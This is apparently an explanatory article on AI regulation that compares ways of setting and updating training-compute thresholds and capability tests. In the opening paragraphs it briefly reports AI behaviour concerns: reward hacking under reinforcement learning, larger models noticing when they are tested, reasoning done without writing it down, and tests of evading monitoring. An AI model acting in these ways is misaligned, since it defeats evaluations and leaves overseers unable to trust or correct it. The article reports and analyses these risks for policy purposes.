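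Kaplan is also concerned about how developers would respond to a limit. A separate report by IT之家 says he expects them to find ways to manipulate the measure. For example, a developer near the limit might leave out text that resembles the test data and teach the missing skill later. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

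Anthropic's recent safety tests provide some support for the worry about reinforcement learning. The company's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models are easier to align, a limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them, which could produce the same trend. He also concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which is the kind of change that worries Pachocki.

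Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their posts might suggest. Pachocki lists perplexity's failure to capture reasoning as a weakness, and his limits would include other measurements. Kaplan would replace the limit on loss with a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Keeping a threshold current

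If lawmakers keep a threshold on operations, they have to decide how to update it, and whether to raise or lower it depends on their goal. A regulator who wants a steady number of cases should raise the threshold about as fast as the largest runs grow, or roughly fourfold a year. One who wants to catch every model above today's level of ability should cut it to a sixth each year. Starting from 10²⁶ operations, the first regulator's threshold would be 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years and the second's would be 2.8 × 10²⁴, nearly 600 times lower.

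Periodic revision lets officials weigh these aims each time. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction. Any agency with the legal power can do this, using published research and the notifications it receives. But the threshold becomes outdated between revisions. At the sixfold rate, one revised every two years is 36 times too loose by the end of each period.

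A threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run needs no new decisions, but someone has to know the size of that run. Companies usually keep it secret, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that outsiders can overestimate it. If outsiders put the largest run at 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it was really 2 × 10²⁶, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10²⁵ instead of 2 × 10²⁵, and models between the two would not be covered. A regulator that collects the totals could do better, but it would have data only from companies required to report. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone by training a single very large model. Hooker's alternative, a percentile of the models released in a period, is less sensitive to one run but needs data on many more models.

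An efficiency adjustment divides the threshold by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that the threshold stays fixed in effective compute. Developers are in the best position to calculate this gain. They can train small models with last year's methods and this year's, and compare the operations needed to reach the same loss. If the old methods need 6 × 10²² operations and the new ones 10²², the gain is sixfold. This comparison leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning, and a gain at small scale may not hold at large scale. Developers would also have a reason to understate the gain. Researchers such as those at Epoch AI can estimate only an industry average, which would be too low for an unusually efficient company.

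Lowering the threshold this way would also soon bring in small developers. At the sixfold rate, it would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations in just under four years, and 29 H100s can perform 10²³ operations in 100 days. Universities and start-ups would then have to report, and any hardware cap meant to enforce the threshold would be difficult to apply because inspectors have trouble finding small clusters.

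Capability tests can be run on the finished model, so they capture gains from any source, including reinforcement learning. The table compares who could carry out each approach.

| Approach | What someone has to know | Who could work it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic revision | How capabilities and the number of large models have changed | Any agency with the legal power |
| Fraction of the largest run | Operations in the largest run | A regulator that collects totals; outsiders only by estimate |
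| Efficiency adjustment | Operations that old and new methods need for the same result | Developers for their own methods; researchers for an average |
| Capability tests | How the finished model performs | Anyone, for public models; developers and evaluators with access, for internal ones |
| Limit on pretraining loss | The raw pretrained model's score on an agreed text | Developers, and auditors with access to the raw model |

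Access for outsiders is improving. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. California has also passed laws to set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

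Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half of the time. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure, because evaluators need new, longer tasks every few months and people must attempt them too so that results can be expressed in human time.

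A threshold that triggers tests still needs updating. If a law requires tests only above 10²⁶ operations, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would be exempt. A law could avoid this by requiring any company whose total spending on AI is large enough to test all its models, whatever their size. Developers would then have less reason to keep individual training runs small, but the regulator would have many more models to examine.
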